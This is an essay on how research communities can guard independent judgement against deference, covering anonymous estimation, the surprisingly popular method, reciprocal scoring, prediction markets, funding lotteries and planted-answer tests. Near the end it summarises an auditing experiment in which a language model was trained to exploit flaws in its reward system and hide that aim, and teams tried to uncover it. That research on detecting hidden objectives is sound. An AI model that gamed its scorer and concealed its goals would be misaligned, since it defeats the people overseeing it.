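The easiest way to protect independent judgement is to write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects made far fewer errors when they first wrote down an answer that they would sign. But the accomplices in that experiment always gave wrong answers, so subjects were always right to stick to their first answer. When colleagues know better, signing an estimate can make a person too stubborn to learn from them.

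Separate judgements are useful because someone can combine them. *Making better decisions in groups* describes studies in which the majority diagnosis of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the best single dermatologist's. People can also talk first, as long as they do it in separate groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people at a public event answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five to agree on answers. Combining the answers of four groups gave better results than combining those of thousands of individuals. A field could likewise let several teams study a question without seeing each other's conclusions until all had finished. The teams would duplicate some work, and good ideas would spread more slowly.

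Keeping people separate while they form their judgements does little if they all start with the same information. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* presents a model in which even modest correlations between people's evidence can make a majority vote among the earliest deciders less accurate than one of them chosen at random.

The *Delphi method* is meant to keep the benefits of discussion while hiding who gave each estimate. An organiser collects anonymous estimates and reasons, sends everybody a summary, and asks for revised estimates, usually for two or three rounds. Participants can't defer to the field's leading figure because they don't know which estimate is hers. The experiments by Becker and colleagues give some indirect support, since influence improved a group's accuracy when no member was central. But in the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, subjects'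 estimates converged without becoming more accurate. An organiser should therefore publish the first-round estimates as well as the last, or readers may take the narrower range as evidence of accuracy. Several rounds can take weeks, and in a small field people may recognise a colleague's reasoning even without a name.

### Saying where a view came from

Researchers who adjust a probability in response to other people can also report the estimate they reached on their own. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Tsvi's sequel to his essay on deference, recommends sharing both numbers. An engineer might say, "My own analysis gives 10%, but I went up to 25% after hearing what a colleague thinks." Her listeners can then use the 10% as new evidence without counting her colleague's view again.

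It is hard to keep opinions formed by one's own reasoning separate from those adopted out of deference. A reader of Clarke's post on AI timelines pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument from a person she admires may think the argument convinced her, when she was deferring to the person. The argument may also have reached her without the objections to it. The reader added that the two kinds of opinion "bleed into each other over time". Writing down an estimate early would help, since she could look up what she thought before she heard the argument.

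A researcher who has no independent impression can at least name her source. Clarke suggests saying, for example, that one simply follows Ajeya Cotra because nobody else seems to have thought as much about timelines. *Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that someone challenged on a borrowed opinion can refer the challenger to her source. She then doesn't have to invent a defence, and the challenger can argue with someone who knows the subject.

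Nobody seems to have tested whether these habits make a research community more accurate, and they might even backfire. If fifty people announce that they defer to the same forecaster, newcomers learn how popular she is, and in the experiments with songs, people were drawn to what they could see was already popular. The forecaster also has to answer anyone who challenges the people deferring to her. Still, people can correct for deference when they know where opinions came from, as a small example shows.

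### Ten reports from two sources

An engineer gives a new seal design a 20% chance (odds of 1:4) of being better than the old one. Ten colleagues tell her they favour it. She asks each why, and learns that seven are relying on Ana and three on Ben. Ana and Ben each ran a separate test, and either test alone should double her odds.

Ten independent tests would multiply her odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Two tests multiply them by only four, to 4:4, or a probability of 50%. Ana's seven followers don't make her test any stronger than Ben's.

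Now suppose that three of the ten also did a quick check of their own, each worth a factor of 1.2. She should add those checks without counting Ana or Ben again:

| How the engineer counts the reports | Her odds grow by a factor of | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| Two tests | 4 | 50% |
| Two tests and three quick checks | 4 × 1.2³ ≈ 6.9 | 63% |

If Ben had designed his test after reading about Ana's, the two tests might share a mistake, and their combined factor would lie between two and four. The engineer could find this out only by asking Ben. Tracing sources takes a conversation for every report, which is reasonable before a large grant but excessive for a minor decision.

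### Rewarding opinions that surprise

All of this relies on people volunteering what they know. An organiser could instead pay them for good answers, but would have to judge the answers before anyone can check them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to do this and concludes that none is ready for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence is "sparse and weak". Most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

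One of the simpler ideas is to ask people for their own answer and for a guess at how others will answer, then choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, call this the *surprisingly popular* answer and illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a big, historic city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others will get it wrong.

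Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes because it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Each person then treats her own answer as evidence:

- Someone who leans towards yes gives Philadelphia a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of being the capital. She expects 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% of people to say yes.
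- Someone who leans towards no gives it a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance, and expects 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% to say yes.

The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 ≈ 73% yes. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though most people voted against it.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It can also correct for evidence that everybody shares. When art professionals judged whether a painting was worth more than $30,000, they all knew that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counted that knowledge once per person. For a painting worth $100,000, a typical professional was right 30% of the time, and the majority only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

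The gains are smaller for predictions. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on sports and elections. Using only predictions from people who knew the subject well, the method got 130 of 216 football games right, compared with 127.5 for a majority vote (a tie counted as half). It got 91 of 110 election races right, compared with 87.5, and 313 of 465 basketball games, compared with 306.5. When football predictions from people who knew little about the sport were also counted, the method did worse than a majority vote.

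The 2024 survey of alignment researchers happened to include both questions the method needs. The researchers were more hopeful about progress than they expected each other to be, so hope was the surprisingly popular answer. But the method relies on their having a fair idea of how many colleagues would be hopeful if hope were justified, and how many if it weren't. They might have underestimated their colleagues' hope simply because pessimists write more. Prelec and colleagues also warn that the method finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, which is wrong if that evidence misleads everybody.

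### Paying people to predict each other

In *reciprocal scoring*, an organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best plan is to do the same.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on ten questions whose answers arrived within a month, such as vaccination numbers and oil prices. They randomly split 1,284 people into three groups. They told one group that prizes would go to those who came closest to the real outcome, another that prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. People rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcome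 (median standardised errors of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding them for matching the outcome.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that the participants had to match superforecasters, whom they probably thought more accurate than themselves. In a long-horizon field, nobody has a track record on the main question, so an organiser can't assemble such a panel. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, in which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for this subject, acknowledges that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

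A *self-resolving prediction market* uses a similar idea. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current probability and can change it. After each trade, the market has a small chance, say 2%, of closing. It then pays traders for how far they moved the probability towards its final value, so they earn nothing if everyone repeats the same number. The last few traders instead receive a flat fee, because they could too easily influence the final value. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) prove in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if the others are honest.

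The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. Ana's and Ben's ten followers break the second assumption. If each of them doubles the odds on the new seal, the price ends at 99.6%, and the market pays them for pushing it there. A trader who has traced the sources knows the price should be 50%, but she loses money if she pulls it down and later traders push it back up. In an ordinary market, she would make money over many such bets, because bets on the seals would turn out to win only about half the time.

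Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster's own test gives a method a 20% chance of working, but she expects the other team to say 60% because a famous researcher did. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of the two numbers. With equal weights she says 40%. If the organiser triples the prize to get people to work harder, she says 50%. The paper avoids this conflict by assuming that forecasters know nothing about each other's views except what their own evidence suggests, an assumption that fails in a field with a well-known leader.

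Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters might leave out evidence that the other team lacks, and they propose large teams as a remedy. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. This works for evidence that anybody could find, but not for evidence that only one person has, such as a crack that only one engineer has seen.

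People can also coordinate on purpose. In an experiment Lehmann describes, participants who were paid for matching each other soon settled on false reports that earned more, while people on a fixed fee told the truth more often. But paying people by comparison with peers can get them to collect evidence. In another experiment Lehmann reviews, people had to finish a tedious task to draw a marble that helped them identify the right box. They did the most work when they bet on the true answer, less when they bet on their peers' answers, and least when they had no bet. So these methods may reduce one kind of crowding out, the failure to gather evidence, but worsen another, the failure to report it.

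### Hiding names

Hiding authors' names is a direct way to limit the influence of eminent people. One suggestion for alignment research is a competition in which judges compare two anonymous proposals point by point, asking which better addresses each possible safety problem. Winners would gain status from the comparison, which their existing reputation would not influence.

In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the paper got worse reviews with no name on it than with the Nobel laureate's, but better reviews than with the novice's. Hiding names can therefore help unknown authors a good deal, but it also removes any information the names give about quality. A reviewer who can't check a long experiment may reasonably want to know whether the author's earlier experiments held up.

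Funders could keep most of that information by reviewing in two steps. Reviewers would score the idea without a name, then see who wrote it and explain in writing any change to the score. The record would show how often weak proposals got funded because of who wrote them, and later whether those projects succeeded. The second step would matter more for a grant to build something large than for a theoretical paper, because the success of a large project depends heavily on who builds it. In a field as small as AI safety, reviewers will often guess who wrote a proposal, particularly if she has already described her idea online.

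### Spreading the bets

A researcher with an unusual idea needs only one funder to back it. Suppose each of three funders has a 30% chance of backing a certain good proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If all three follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 30%. To get the benefit of independence, funders have to choose different advisers and keep their verdicts private until everyone has decided. A funder who hears that others have turned the proposal down may be swayed, like a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper.

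Having three independent funders also gives bad proposals three chances. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a particular bad proposal, it has a 27% chance of being funded. That is tolerable when a bad project only wastes a grant. It is worse when a project could do serious harm, such as work that might help someone build a dangerous system, because the most optimistic funder can back it even if the other two refuse. Applicants also have to write three applications.

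A *partial lottery* reduces influence within a single funder. Reviewers accept the clearly good proposals, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots for the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have both used versions of it. Suppose forty proposals remain for the draw, half of them good, and there is money for ten. A lottery will pick five good ones on average. If reviewers could pick six, the funder loses one good project by using the lottery. In return, reviewers can't favour a friend's proposal within the middle group.

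The lottery also gives the funder something close to an experiment, since only chance separates the ten winners from the thirty losers. The funder can compare the two groups after a few years to learn what its money achieved, though in a field where results take longer than that, it might have little to compare except publications and citations. A lottery doesn't help an applicant whom reviewers put in the bottom group because they had never heard of her, or someone who never applied because she assumed the funder wanted a different kind of work.

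### Short-term forecasts and replication

These methods make the best of scarce feedback, whereas creating more would address the cause of the problem. The easiest way to create more is to have researchers forecast results that will arrive soon. For example, before a laboratory tests a safety method on its next model, researchers could each give a probability that it will work, and someone could publish their scores after the test. In Almaatouq and colleagues' experiment, even people who saw only their own scores made better estimates.

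Scoring people's forecasts can show that they predict poorly. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that the average forecaster's error score on 54 questions was no better than chance (0.466, against 0.465 for chance, where lower is better). The simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it.

A few questions aren't enough to identify the best forecaster, though. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 6% for all of them while another says 30%. There is about a 9% chance that two or more of the events happen, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score despite being much further from the truth. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this luck with a method that finds the combination of forecasts that best fits the outcomes,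 then scores each person against the other forecasters' combined view. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scores did. The method brings peer opinion back into the scoring, but it uses real outcomes to determine which peers count.

Someone also has to write the forecasting questions. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (Rogers, 2022) describes two hypothetical groups of climate scientists who disagree about storms. They have to negotiate to replace "Will the new model be more accurate?" with a specific question, such as "Will Kansas have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024?" The negotiation is useful in itself because it forces both groups to say what would count against their views. But in technical fields, the only people able to judge the result are often the forecasters' rivals. Rogers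 proposes a public database in which experts earn reputation points for asking questions, making predictions and agreeing on what happened. This would take a lot of experts' time, and a group that shares a bias could still agree on the wrong reading of a result.

Prediction markets work less well for forecasts with distant deadlines, because traders must wait to be paid. A contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents today to someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, even if she is certain it will pay. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that longer horizons made market prices less accurate, and that paying interest on traders' holdings brought accuracy close to that of short-term markets. Interest can't help with forecasts of a global catastrophe because, as Lehmann notes, a promise of payment after one motivates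 nobody.

Replication gives feedback on published work, and a field can get some of the benefit without repeating every study. Suppose researchers forecast whether each of ten results will hold up, and the organiser then picks one at random to repeat. Because nobody knows in advance which one it will be, everyone has a reason to forecast all ten honestly. If the organiser makes the prize ten times as large, the expected reward is the same as if every study had been repeated. The field gets ten careful forecasts from one replication, though only one of the forecasts is tested. AI safety is well suited to this method because repeating an experiment on a public model can take days, while a medical trial takes years.

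### Planting the answer

When direct feedback is scarce, researchers can set up tests with hidden answers. The physicists who run LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves, had a few members secretly add false signals to the data to see whether the rest would find them. Rogers mentions this alongside CASP, a competition in which biologists predict protein structures that others have measured but not yet published. Everyone's work is checked against the same hidden answer, so a laboratory's fame doesn't affect whether its result is judged correct.

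The 2025 auditing experiment at Anthropic brought this method to AI safety. Researchers trained a language model to seek high ratings from the system that scored its answers, including by exploiting that system's flaws, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model into revealing itself, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

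The result suggests that access matters a great deal, which is useful for governments deciding what outside inspectors should see. Four teams are too few to show how often audits succeed, since three successes in four attempts would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The winners used several methods, so settling the argument about sparse autoencoders would take an experiment that assigns tools to teams at random.

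False alarms also matter, especially outside the laboratory. A team given a model to audit has good reason to think there is something to find. Suppose an audit detects 75% of hidden objectives but also wrongly reports one in 20% of the models that have none. If 5% of models have a hidden objective, only about 16% of the alarms will be real. Future exercises could measure the false alarm rate by including models with nothing planted in them.

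The limitation that is hardest to overcome is still that people chose the flaw, so auditors may get good at finding only the kinds that researchers know how to install. Organisers can reduce this risk by having rival groups plant the flaws and by varying the method each time. This is expensive because each exercise needs a specially trained model and several skilled teams. The exercises also have to use existing systems, so they can't directly test whether auditors would find flaws in more capable ones.

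### Why a field still needs deference

*Tools for deferring gracefully* defends people who defer by pointing out how long it would take to investigate everything independently. A researcher who spent six months on each of forty important questions would need twenty years, and would then have to start again because the evidence on the first question would have changed. Since investigating something properly is hard work, it is respectable to choose a few questions and rely on others for the rest, as long as one says so.

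A community can divide this work. If a hundred researchers cared about twenty questions, five could investigate each one separately and the other 95 could use the average of their answers. If the five made independent errors, that average would typically be less than half as far from the truth as one investigator's answer. Each researcher would have to master only one question. If all hundred instead tried to form their own view on every question, they would produce a hundred shallow opinions on each, probably based on the same few blog posts.

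Newcomers gain the most from deference. A new student can't know which ideas people tried and abandoned ten years ago, and a senior colleague can save her from repeating them. This is true even in a field without feedback on its main question, because much of what senior people know is about smaller questions that did get answers. That knowledge is a weaker reason to adopt their view of which large problem matters most. Tsvi, who has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, describes how they go around workshops asking established experts what to work on. He says he never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to".

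Joint projects need agreement too. If forty engineers each built their part of a waste store to suit the seal they preferred, the parts wouldn't fit. But they only have to agree on what to build. An engineer who expects the chosen seal to fail can record her own estimate and reasons before work begins, then build the seal as well as she can. When the first measurements arrive in forty years, people can look up who expected what.
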